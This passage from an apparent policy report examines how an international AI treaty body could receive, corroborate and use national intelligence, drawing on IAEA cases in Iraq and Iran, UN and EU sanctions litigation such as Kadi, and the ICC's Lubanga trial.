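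Monitoring equipment in data centres would create similar opportunities. A device that records hashes of network traffic is connected to the cable that carries the traffic, so whoever builds it could add a hidden way to copy the data. The optical splitters in the design by Cankaya and colleagues reduce this risk, but the operator would still need to inspect anything else the visitors brought in. UNSCOM's cameras did their official job throughout, so testing that they worked would not have revealed the antennas.

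### The forged Niger papers

Suppliers of intelligence can also mislead an international body, deliberately or not. In early 2003 the United States was arguing that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, based partly on a set of letters about a purchase of uranium from Niger. American officials gave copies to the IAEA in February, about four months after the United States obtained them.

IAEA staff compared the letters with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. The formats and signatures did not match, and one letter carried the name of a minister who had left office years earlier. On 7 March the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the papers were not authentic. Hibbs writes that ElBaradei and the agency received the 2005 Nobel Peace Prize partly for rejecting the intelligence about renewed nuclear work in Iraq.

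The check took about a month and required real letters for comparison but no spies. The agency could do it because it had the documents themselves. If the United States had supplied only a summary to protect its source, the agency would have had no signature to examine. However, an international body that refuses to endorse a false report cannot stop a powerful member from acting on it. The United States invaded Iraq less than two weeks after ElBaradei spoke.

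### Iran's disputed documents

In 2003 Iran admitted that it had failed to declare some nuclear materials and activities. The IAEA later received documents known as the "alleged studies", which seemed to describe Iranian research on a nuclear weapon. In *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*, Peter Jenkins, Britain's ambassador to the agency from 2001 to 2006, repeats a former German official's claim that the documents reached German intelligence in 2004 through a member of the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, a group opposed to Iran's government.

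ElBaradei at first doubted the documents were genuine. In August 2007 he agreed on a work plan with Iran to settle the agency's outstanding questions. Other governments then supplied more information, and in early 2008 the agency began to treat the studies as evidence of a "possible military dimension". In November 2011, under ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, the agency published an assessment based largely on this material. Jenkins thinks the assessment persuaded European governments to adopt harsh economic sanctions.

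Iran never saw all the documents. Jenkins accepts that nobody has proved any of them false, but argues that the suppliers had motives to fabricate evidence and that the documents contained errors nobody had satisfactorily explained. Two former IAEA officials he quotes, Tariq Rauf and Robert Kelley, blame a structural weakness in the agency, which had no open procedure for confirming that supplied intelligence was authentic and no established way to show it to the accused state or the board.

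The dispute spread beyond Iran. Hibbs reports that Russian diplomats mocked the agency's "information-driven" inspections as "intelligence-driven". According to the Carnegie Endowment, perhaps a dozen states, led by Russia, would not endorse the agency's plans for further changes in 2012. Iran's ambassador accused Western countries of using the issue to enter the "national security domain" of developing countries. Iran was defending itself and Russia its partner, but they attracted support because other governments could not see how the agency chose its evidence.

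Leaks made matters worse. In 2012 officials from a country critical of Iran gave the Associated Press a document with calculations of a nuclear explosion's yield. Hibbs believes the IAEA had probably already seen it and discussed whether it was genuine. People in Vienna speculated that the leakers wanted to prevent negotiations with Iran. Any supplier that gives a document to an international body can still publish it when the timing suits.

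Iran also seems to have benefited from a leak. OODA Loop's *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records to Evade Nuclear Probes* summarises an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*, which found that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents. The documents circulated among senior officials, who could then prepare cover stories and falsify records before inspectors asked questions. Carnegie and Carson's bank vault should prevent this harm. A violator that sees an investigator's questions in advance may be able to evade them without knowing the source behind them.

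### The archive from Tehran

In 2015, Amano issued the agency's final assessment of Iran's past work, and the board closed the inquiry that December. In 2018, Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, unveiled it on 30 April. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, said the files showed high-explosive research for nuclear weapons at the Parchin military site, as reported in The Algemeiner's *Israeli Intelligence Trove Reveals Shortcomings of Iran Nuclear Inspections by IAEA* (2018).

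The archive made it less likely that somebody had invented the earlier documents, but it too came from an interested party. Physical evidence was more convincing. In September 2018 Netanyahu publicly asked the IAEA to inspect another warehouse in Tehran, and critics attacked the agency for not responding quickly, according to The Algemeiner's *International nuclear agency assailed for ignoring critical Israeli intelligence* (2018). Inspectors took samples there in early 2019 and found particles of processed uranium, even though the public request had given Iran months to clear the building. The agency now had its own evidence, which did not depend on trusting Israel.

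The agency later connected some undeclared sites to weapons work before 2003. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* says that this added detail to what was already known and did not indicate whether Iran intended to build weapons in the future. A treaty body may therefore establish past violations quite firmly without showing whether a state plans to build weapons, which is the question that worries governments most.

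The archive also clearly illustrates the influence that Carnegie and Carson describe. According to the Italian research institute IAI, Israel has released its intelligence selectively and gradually, which has kept international pressure on Iran and repeatedly led the IAEA to open investigations. Israel is one of the 14 countries in Carnegie and Carson's study, but its allies have little reason to send the IAEA files about Israel.

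### The breakdown since 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board adopted a resolution against Iran for failing to meet its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined in. Shortly before the war, Iran had told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the strikes began, but they cancelled. By November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

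An agreement in September 2025 was supposed to restore inspections. It had no timetable, and Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) judged it already in trouble because UN sanctions were about to return. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that strikes hit nuclear facilities in this war too. At a Security Council meeting in October, the agency's current director general, Rafael Grossi, asked for immediate access.

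Since the strikes on Iran in June 2025, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have visited only one Iranian facility, the undamaged nuclear power station at Bushehr. The agency has been unable to verify a stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade, although its guidelines call for a check every month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspections.

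Iran says it will not discuss monitoring while the American president threatens to attack it. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the IAEA's board that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran also complained to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to make sure nobody disclosed or misused the information it held.

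That request is awkward for a government that reportedly exploited the agency's own secret documents. The attackers also didn't need a leak from the IAEA to find the main plants at Natanz and Fordow, since the plants' locations were public. But a government under attack has little reason to help anyone learn which of its facilities and materials survived. MIRI's drafts would allow members to bomb a suspected AI project as a last resort. Once an attack seemed likely, the suspected state would probably stop cooperating with inspectors, just when other members most needed the inspectors' reports.

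### Why inspectors and spies need each other

Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that intelligence services are flexible and better at finding the first signs of secret activity, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to enter a site and confirm or disprove an allegation. To investigate hidden activity, inspectors need the services to tell them where to look. Acton acknowledges that sharing intelligence is controversial and risky for both sides, but considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements.

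The Iraqi and North Korean cases support this view, since neither spies nor inspectors did well alone. Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, quoted in *Verification, Compliance and Enforcement* (2015), says that without international verification, a handful of national intelligence agencies would decide who had complied. Most countries would then have to accept the word of a foreign service with its own interests.

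Inspectors would contribute less in AI cases than in nuclear ones unless they arrived quickly. Uranium particles were still in the Tehran warehouse after months of warning, but a computer cluster leaves no such residue once removed. Empty racks and a large power supply would be suspicious but would not show how many operations the chips had done or whether anyone had used them to train a model.

### Working rules for supplied intelligence

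The cases suggest that a treaty body should let very few people read raw intelligence. According to Rauf and Kelley, governments usually share intelligence with the IAEA by giving it to the head of inspections or a special assistant in the director general's office, or by holding a closed briefing at an embassy. Officials interviewed by Carnegie and Carson thought leaks were rare when governments dealt with a short list of approved staff in a specialised organisation. In an AI treaty body, a unit of perhaps a dozen people could read each report and turn it into a task for colleagues, such as checking an address against the register, and the colleagues would see only the task.

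The drawback of a small unit is that its mistakes are hard to notice. Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's representative at the IAEA, complained in 2014 that member states simply had to trust the secretariat's choice of information. A treaty body could partly address this complaint by having a second team, drawn from different countries, review the unit's decisions on old cases.

Somebody has to independently corroborate whatever the unit receives. Requiring this before every inspection would be too strict, because the inspection may be the only way to get independent evidence. A single credible report could justify a question or a visit, but a finding against a state would need evidence the body had collected itself. Because evidence from a computing site disappears quickly, the body should first secure what it can get without alerting the suspect, such as commercial satellite images and records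 held by foreign chip sellers.

The accused state must also have a chance to answer. Rauf and Kelley recommend following the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban treaties, under which an accuser presents its case and supporting evidence to the executive council and the accused state responds. Berdennikov wanted the IAEA to go further and disclose the origin of any information that its own inspectors had not gathered. That would give states a real defence against false allegations, but few intelligence services would share anything on those terms, because they want to hide the origin most of all.

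As a compromise, the body could tell the accused what it had allegedly done, where and when, and show it the body's own evidence without naming the original source. This works for a tip about a warehouse, because the inspectors' count of the chips can replace the tip as evidence. It does not work when the dispute is about whether a document is genuine, as in the Iranian case. If the supplier will not let the accused see such a document, the body should use it only as a lead and base no finding on it. The body could also wait until inspectors were at the gate before giving details, so the accused had less time to remove anything.

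The last rule is that suppliers of intelligence should get nothing special in return. Rauf and Kelley write that the IAEA cannot serve as a "feedback loop" that tells intelligence agencies whether their information was right. Suppose a service sends an AI treaty body 40 addresses, some of them little more than guesses, and the body reports back what inspectors found in each building. The service would then have used the inspectors to spy on 40 foreign sites, perhaps including a military command centre.

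Some feedback is unavoidable, because a state that supplies intelligence and sits on the council will learn the result of an inspection. The body can limit the damage by giving all council members the same short report, covering only whether the site complied with the treaty. But an intelligence service that never learns why its tip was wrong may go on trusting a bad source.

### If two rivals receive everything

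MIRI's November agreement would give the United States and China unfiltered access to all the information the treaty body received or generated. How this access would affect these rules depends on which state is under suspicion.

| Rule | Suspect is the United States or China | Suspect is another country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few readers | The suspect's own government reads the report | Two foreign governments read it |
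| Independent corroboration | The suspect can remove evidence first | Inspectors can still do it, unless one of the two warns the suspect |
| A chance for the accused to answer | The suspect sees everything, including clues to the source | The suspect depends on what the council chooses to show it |
| No special return for suppliers | Both powers receive all inspection results | Both powers receive all inspection results |

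Only independent corroboration would still work reasonably well, and only in cases against other countries. Accused countries would have very unequal rights to answer. China would see all the evidence against it, including the resolution of an American photograph, while Brazil might see hardly any of the evidence against it.

The treaty body would no longer reduce the harm from disclosure that Carnegie and Carson describe, so neither power would send it secrets about the other. The United States might still report on third countries, but even those reports could reveal American methods to Chinese analysts, so it would probably remove the details first. The body would then receive the kind of degraded evidence that the IAEA has struggled to authenticate.

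The nuclear record offers little guidance on this problem, because under an AI treaty the two most important suppliers of intelligence would also be the two most important suspects. None of the 14 countries that Carnegie and Carson studied is among the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and other powerful suppliers gave the IAEA intelligence about weaker states, and did not have to worry that the agency would pass their secrets to the main suspect.

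The drafters could reduce the problem by giving both powers the instrument readings, inspectors' reports and the body's conclusions, while keeping raw intelligence and whistleblowers' reports in the small receiving unit under originator control. The United States and China would then have to accept that the unit might hold a secret report about them. Most IAEA members already face that possibility. The five recognised nuclear powers have had much less to fear from it, because the agency has no duty to search their territory for secret weapons work.

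## Can shared intelligence justify sanctions?

If a treaty body confirmed a violation, sanctions would be the most likely penalty short of force. MIRI's drafts let the executive council call for sanctions, but national governments and the EU would have to impose them. In many countries, the target could then challenge them in court and demand the evidence.

The evidence needed depends on the target of the sanctions. Members that stopped selling chips to a state would need to show that its government ordered the violation or let it happen. Other governments would judge that case politically, and courts would seldom be involved, although in 2021 the European Court of Justice, the EU's top court, let Venezuela challenge EU sanctions. To freeze a company's assets, members would have to show that the company itself did the prohibited work, rather than a customer or sister company. Sanctions could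 also target a manager, who could lose access to bank accounts and the right to travel. Members could rarely tell from data centre logs who gave an order, so they would need further evidence against a manager, such as a signed contract.

### How a name gets onto a list

A government that wants the UN to freeze the assets of a suspected member of Al-Qaida or Islamic State sends the name to a sanctions committee. It attaches a "statement of case", which should be as detailed as possible, and any supporting documents it can provide. The committee, made up of the Security Council's 15 members, decides by consensus and then publishes a summary of reasons. According to the ECJ in *Commission and Others v Kadi* (2013), the committee bases this summary on material that the proposing government says can be disclosed. The government can therefore protect its sources throughout, much as it can under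 originator control.

The public may learn very little when someone is sanctioned. When the UN Security Council (2026) added an Iraqi man to its sanctions list in March, its notice gave his aliases, his mother's name and a line describing him as a financial manager of Islamic State, and referred readers to the summary of reasons. The Charity and Security Network explains that the UN has three working days after publishing a name to notify the country where it believes the target is. Every UN member then has to freeze the target's assets, although most have seen only the summary.

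### The Kadi cases

The case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, exposed a problem with this procedure. On 12 October 2001 the US Treasury designated him a global terrorist. The UN committee listed him five days later at America's request, and the EU froze his assets, but nobody told him why. In 2008 the ECJ annulled the EU measure against him because he had been given no chance to answer the allegations. The court left the measure in force for three months to give the EU time to correct its procedure, according to Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial*.

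The UN committee then released its summary of reasons, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, used it to keep Kadi on the list. Kadi sued again. This time he knew the allegations, but neither he nor the judges had seen any evidence for them, because the Commission had received only the summary. A lower EU court annulled the listing, and in July 2013 the ECJ upheld that result.

The two courts gave different reasons. The lower court had held that withholding the evidence violated Kadi's rights. The ECJ held that the Commission could not disclose evidence it did not have, so not disclosing it was not in itself a violation. But the ECJ also held that the burden of proving the allegations was on the Commission, not Kadi.

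The judges checked whether each allegation was detailed enough and supported by evidence. They found the allegation that Kadi had owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists too vague, because it named neither the firms nor the extremists and gave no dates. The allegation that he had founded and directed the Muwafaq Foundation, which the summary linked to Al-Qaida, was detailed enough. But European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013) explains that the judges found no evidence for it or any of the other allegations.

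The judgment still allows an authority to rely on secret evidence. EU judges can ask the authority for any relevant evidence, including confidential material, and they decide whether security requires keeping it from the target. If it does not, and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence, the judges ignore it. If it does, the authority can give the target a summary, and the judges consider how much weight the evidence loses because the target could not answer it. A listing stands if at least one of the reasons for it is specific, proved and sufficient by itself. For a first listing, the authority may freeze the target's assets before giving its reasons, so that the target has no time to move them.

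This is a serious problem for Carnegie and Carson's proposal that members receive only an international body's conclusion. Governments might accept the conclusion, but an EU court would give it no more weight than the UN's summary received in Kadi's case. A treaty body would have to hand over some evidence too.

Judicial review was also slow. The UN removed Kadi from its own list in 2012, according to FDD's *Europe's Top Court Rejects Sanctions Against Saudi Businessman* (2013). That was about eleven years after it had added him, and before the ECJ had held its hearing in the second case.

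### The UN Ombudsperson

In 2009 the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the Al-Qaida list. *Non Judicial Adjudication in International Law* (Lang, 2021) describes this as a grudging response to the first Kadi judgment. A listed person or company can apply directly, without a lawyer. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, discusses the case with the applicant, and sends the sanctions committee a report with a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee opposes it or a member refers it to the Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto.

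To judge whether a sanctions listing is justified, the Ombudsperson has to read the secret file behind it. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson argues that this gives applicants an independent review even when they cannot see the file. But governments decide whether to open their files to the Ombudsperson. By 2016 only one had signed a formal agreement on access (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2016), though others had made less formal arrangements. Romania signed one the following year (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, 2017).

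The ECJ held in 2013 that the UN's improved procedures still did not provide effective judicial protection. The UN Ombudsperson can recommend removing a name from the sanctions list but cannot declare that the listing was unlawful from the start. A similar reviewer would nevertheless be useful to an AI treaty, because a government may let one trusted person read a file that it would never send to a court. The treaty should require any government that proposes a name to give the reviewer access to the supporting intelligence. Otherwise, the reviewer would have to negotiate access with each intelligence service separately, as the UN Ombudsperson has done.

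### Secret evidence in American courts

American law lets judges rely much more on evidence that the target never sees. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American asset freezes, allows the government to show classified evidence to the court in private, without the target or its lawyers present. The judge decides only whether the government could reasonably reach its decision on the file it had, not whether the allegations are true.

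Kadi also sued in the United States, where a federal judge in Washington upheld his listing in March 2012. Sixteen months later he won at the ECJ. The cases differed, since the US Treasury was defending its own file and Kadi told the ECJ that the American grounds were quite different. But the results suggest that a treaty member that supplied the original intelligence could use all of it in its own courts, while a member that had only the treaty body's report might lose.

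American judges set limits on the use of classified evidence. In a case about the Oregon branch of the Al-Haramain charity, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury should have considered giving the charity an unclassified summary or letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the file. The court still upheld the sanctions listing because it thought neither step would have changed the outcome.

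In 2021 another judge blocked the Defense Department from treating the phone maker Xiaomi as a Chinese military company. The department's main evidence was an award Xiaomi's founder had received from a Chinese ministry and the company's investment in 5G networks and AI. The judge found this evidence far too weak, since many ordinary technology companies invest in 5G and AI.

### What the United States publishes about AI companies

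In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer of language models, and several of its subsidiaries to the Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send American technology to anyone on this list. The department said the companies had advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It did not name a military customer, a contract or a date in the notice. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. In March the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur, again with brief reasons.

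Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decide who goes on the US Entity List. They need reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company acts against American security or foreign policy interests. The facts can stay secret. The officials can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. A listed company can ask for removal in writing, but Congress has exempted these decisions from the usual form of judicial review.

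The reason given for listing Zhipu is about as vague as the allegation about Kadi's Albanian firms, and it would probably fail the ECJ's test for an asset freeze. But governments can impose export restrictions on weaker evidence because these are milder: they stop others from selling to a company but do not take away anything it owns. Treaty members could likewise restrict chip sales to a suspect soon after a credible report, and freeze its assets only when they had evidence that a court would accept. If they act that early, however, an innocent company could lose its suppliers without ever learning why.

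### When a great power ends shared monitoring

Someone also has to monitor whether countries obey sanctions. From 2009, a UN panel of eight experts did this for the sanctions on North Korea. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, which expired at the end of April. That October, 11 countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the work, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

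| | UN Panel of Experts | MSMT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate | Security Council resolution, renewed each year | Agreement among 11 countries |
| Sources | Information from UN members, the panel's own inquiries, open sources | Information from participating governments, private companies and open sources |
| Output | Two reports a year on the sanctions as a whole | Three reports between May 2025 and September 2026, each on one subject |
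| Standing | UN body whose members included Chinese and Russian experts | No UN authority, and no Chinese or Russian members |

The MSMT's reports are detailed. One from October 2025 found that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $1.65 billion in nine months, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) called that report one of the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's cyber operations.

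MSMT's latest report, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans work abroad in violation of UN sanctions, and that they earned their government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. Before publication, MSMT notified 35 countries, gave those it named a chance to respond, and included replies that contained substantial new information.

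Sanctions followed within weeks. On 12 October 2026 the EU sanctioned three people and four organisations, including the Russian property developer Samolet and its chief executive, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets alleged North Korea-Russia arms trade in expanded sanctions crackdown* (2026). Ten European countries outside the EU aligned with the decision. Australia and the United States also imposed sanctions that month. In Global Affairs Canada's *Joint Statement on Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK) Sanctions* (2026), the governments described all these sanctions as building on the MSMT's reporting.

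This is good evidence that a veto cannot stop a determined group of countries from investigating and imposing sanctions, but weaker evidence that the reports caused the sanctions. The United States and Australia belong to the MSMT, so they helped supply the information and publish the findings as well as impose the penalties. North Korea has called the team a US-backed "ghost group", according to Hou (2026) in *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*. Some Security Council members with less of a stake also seem to think the team lacks the authority of a UN body. Security Council Report suggests that the team could gain credibility by admitting more countries and explaining how it works.

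The greater loss is in enforcement. The MSMT estimates that about 98 percent of the workers are in China and Russia. Neither country took part in the report, and the team found that Russia disguises many of the workers as students. No UN experts now investigate who is violating the sanctions. The UN list still exists, and officials updated an entry on 13 November, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

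### A trigger that no single power could veto

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran expected this kind of veto and designed a way around it. The deal lifted UN sanctions, but any participant could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its promises. Unless the Council then adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, they returned automatically. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions, which Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) calls a "reverse veto".

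France, Germany and Britain gave this notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September only China, Russia, Pakistan and Algeria voted to keep the sanctions lifted, according to Daily Excelsior's *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran 'snapback' sanctions ahead of deadline*. A resolution needs nine votes, so nobody had to use a veto. Another attempt failed later that month, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

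The trigger legally restored the sanctions but could not make them work in practice. Russia and China deny that the sanctions are back in force. A UN committee and a panel of experts were supposed to oversee them, but the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* reports that the dispute had prevented the committee from operating normally by June 2026. Liberia proposed that UN staff report on the sanctions in the meantime. Secretary-General António Guterres had nominated experts for the panel, but the Council never approved them. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 members supported it, according to Newsday's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

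Massoud (2026) reports in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* that the veto came eight days after the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council over its dispute with inspectors. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the United States has since pushed for a separate group to monitor the sanctions. The designers had protected the single decision to restore sanctions, but a permanent member can still block the appointments and renewals that oversight depends on.

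The trigger also had no standard of evidence. The three governments had to declare that Iran had broken the deal, but no court or expert body had to agree with them. An AI treaty that copied this procedure would let one member start sanctions with a mistaken or dishonest report. A safer procedure would require the treaty body's staff to confirm the main facts before the body accepted a notice.

### What a treaty body's report would need

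In the earlier example, a Brazilian company splits a training run among four cloud providers. A report that it "used foreign data centres for prohibited AI development" might be enough for an American export restriction. An EU asset freeze would need a much more specific report. It could allege that the company, identified by its registration number and owner, rented 500 H100s from each of four named providers from 3 to 19 March and used them together for one unauthorised training run of about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

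Billing records would prove the number of chips and the dates, and network logs would support the claim that the four jobs were really one job. The treaty body could attach both to its report, with a statement from each provider that the copies were genuine. If an intercepted message had first led investigators to the company, the report would not need to mention the message.

The weak point is the estimate of computation, which assumes that the chips ran at 40 percent of their top speed. At 35 percent, the total would be about 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP, just below the limit of 10²⁴, and a good lawyer would use that to challenge the claim that the run broke the limit. The report should therefore give a range and explain the method. It should also include an allegation that doesn't depend on the exact figure. Under MIRI's drafts, for example, the run would be far above the reporting threshold of 10²²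 FLOP at any plausible speed. Since the ECJ needs only one sufficient reason to uphold a listing, the failure to report could support it even if the judges rejected the claim about the limit.

The report should include the company's answer and the treaty body's response to it, because EU authorities have to consider the target's side carefully and impartially. The MSMT's practice of notifying governments before publication is a useful model, provided the treaty body has already secured the records. Allegations that rest on secret evidence should go in a separate part of the report. For each one, the state that supplied the evidence should approve a summary that the target may read, and agree in advance whether judges or an independent reviewer may see the rest. If a state refuses both, it can still use its intelligence for its own sanctions, but other members should not rely on that intelligence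 for theirs.

A veto would do the most harm if the council controlled the report. If the United States or China blocked a finding under the November agreement, the other members might never see the evidence. The treaty could instead require the technical staff to send the releasable part of every report to all members before the council votes. A veto would still prevent an official finding and any joint call for sanctions, but each member could use the evidence under its own law. The staff should also have a permanent mandate, since Russia could close the North Korea panel only because the panel's mandate expired every year.

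Members could go further and agree in advance to restrict chip sales to a violator starting 30 days after a confirmed report, unless the council voted to stop the restrictions. Neither the United States nor China could then block them alone. But a country that rejected the report could keep selling chips to the violator, and members would have to decide whether to sanction that country's companies too.

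## Can shared intelligence support prosecutions?

Sanctions can cut a violator off from chips and money, but only a criminal court can send somebody to prison, and criminal courts demand stronger evidence. In Kadi's case, one specific and proved allegation would have been enough to keep his assets frozen. Criminal courts in most countries convict only if the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt about any part of the offence. In the earlier example of pooled lists, a building flagged by two independent alarms had a 39 percent chance of containing a hidden data centre. That is a good enough reason to inspect the building, but not enough proof to convict its owner.

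### Why intelligence fails as evidence

Suppose an intelligence report contains the line "a source with good access states that the company trained a large model in Ireland in March". Police could act on it, but a prosecutor could hardly use it, because nobody in court would know who the source was, how they had learned this or whether the service had paid them. An analyst who read the line aloud would be repeating somebody else's claim, which is hearsay. Many courts restrict hearsay because the person who made the claim is not in court to answer questions. The European Convention on Human Rights gives defendants the right to examine the witnesses against them, but intelligence services seldom let a source testify.

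Prosecutors must also disclose material that helps the defence, including anything in their possession that points to innocence, reduces the defendant's guilt or casts doubt on a prosecution witness. If an intelligence service gives prosecutors several reports that support a case and one that weakens it, the defence may be entitled to see the one that weakens it, even if the prosecutor never mentions intelligence in court.

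Courts allow some exceptions to disclosure for national security. The International Criminal Court's *Decision on the consequences of non-disclosure of exculpatory materials* (2008) reviews the European rulings. In *Rowe and Davis v United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights held that a trial was unfair because prosecutors had withheld evidence without first showing it to the trial judge. In *Jasper v United Kingdom*, it accepted secrecy, partly because the judge had kept the need for disclosure under review throughout the trial. In a Finnish case, the courts had been unable to see detailed telephone records, so they could not judge whether the records would have helped the defence. The same problem could arise with cloud logs that courts are unable to see.

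### Using intelligence as a lead

The usual remedy is to use intelligence only as a lead to evidence that a court will accept. In the earlier example of the intercepted invoice, investigators can obtain the seller's own copy, and the seller's bookkeeper can answer questions about it in court.

The objection is that this can hide how a case began. In August 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration passed tips from intercepts and informants to police, and told them to leave the tips out of their reports and testimony. Agents might suggest stopping a particular truck, and the police would find a traffic offence to justify the stop. Officials called the practice "parallel construction" and defended it as a way to protect sources. Even when the police do find drugs, a defendant who does not know about the tip cannot argue that the surveillance behind it was illegal,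 or ask for material in the same file that might help the defence.

Much of this objection disappears if the judge can see the secret material. The US Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 allows a judge to read it in private and approve an unclassified summary for the defence. The government can still refuse to disclose something the judge considers necessary, but the judge can then dismiss the charges.

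### The Lubanga trial

Article 54(3)(e) of the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, lets the prosecutor promise confidentiality for information received "solely for the purpose of generating new evidence". Only the provider can release the prosecutor from that promise. This is close to originator control, with the added condition that the information is for finding other evidence.

The rule nearly ended the court's first trial. Thomas Lubanga, the founder of a Congolese militia, faced charges of recruiting children under 15 and using them in fighting. On 13 June 2008, ten days before the trial was due to start, the judges halted it because the prosecution held 207 items that it could not show the defence. The prosecution considered 95 of them potentially helpful to Lubanga and the other 112 relevant to preparing his defence. The United Nations had supplied 156 of the 207.

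Some of this evidence was central to the case. The prosecution itself said it included indications that Lubanga had tried to demobilise child soldiers, that he lacked command over the people who committed the crimes, and that foreign governments controlled his militia. The judges had seen only 32 documents, all with passages removed.

The prosecution replied that it could not have started the investigation without the UN's information, that UN staff worked in dangerous conditions, and that the defence already had similar evidence from other sources. The judges accepted that the UN had acted in good faith. They doubted that similar evidence could ever replace a missing document and held that it was their job to decide what mattered.

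The judges blamed the prosecution for using the rule routinely. It had collected large amounts of material under promises of secrecy, planning to pick out trial evidence later and then ask permission to use it. They called this "a wholesale and serious abuse". In another Congolese case, about a one-day attack on one village, the prosecution had gathered 1,632 documents in the same way.

In September, the judges refused a first request to resume the trial. By October, the providers had agreed to give them complete access. The International Criminal Court's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2008) upheld the halt and ruled that trial judges must receive confidential material that might help the accused, but cannot pass it to the defence without the provider's consent. If withholding the material makes a fair trial impossible, the judges can suspend the case until circumstances change.

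In November the judges examined each document and any passages the prosecution still wanted to remove, according to a hearing transcript quoted in Opinio Juris' *Stay Lifted in the Lubanga Trial (Updated)* (2008). The International Criminal Court's *Stay of proceedings in the Lubanga case is lifted* reports that they then lifted the suspension because the reasons for it had "fallen away". The trial opened in January 2009, and the court convicted Lubanga in March 2012.

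The delay was only about five months at this stage, but the court could not have forced the UN to cooperate. The UN wanted international trials to succeed and would have been embarrassed to wreck the first one. An intelligence service protecting an informant in Beijing might be far more stubborn. Investigators for an AI treaty would also depend on a few suppliers, so they too would be tempted to accept everything in confidence and worry about consent later.

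### The Khan network in court

The nuclear smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, whose confession led to Resolution 1540, shows that stopping a shipment is much easier than convicting the people behind it. In October 2003 the United States and Britain used intelligence about centrifuge parts bound for Libya to have a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials seized the parts without having to prove anyone's guilt.

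Prosecutors had a much harder time. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, estimate that the network involved more than 50 key people. Most never faced trial. Pakistan pardoned Khan, and Malaysia held his right-hand man, B. S. A. Tahir, for four years under a security law without charging him.

Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer, stood trial in Mannheim in 2006 for helping Libya's nuclear programme, but the case collapsed. DW's *German on Trial for Role in Global Nuclear Mafia* attributes this to the court's finding that the government had withheld documents. BASIC's *You rang, Dr Khan?* reports that the judges threw out testimony from Tahir, who claimed that Lerch had received 28 million euros. Both accounts could be true, since defence lawyers had complained early in the trial about missing documents.

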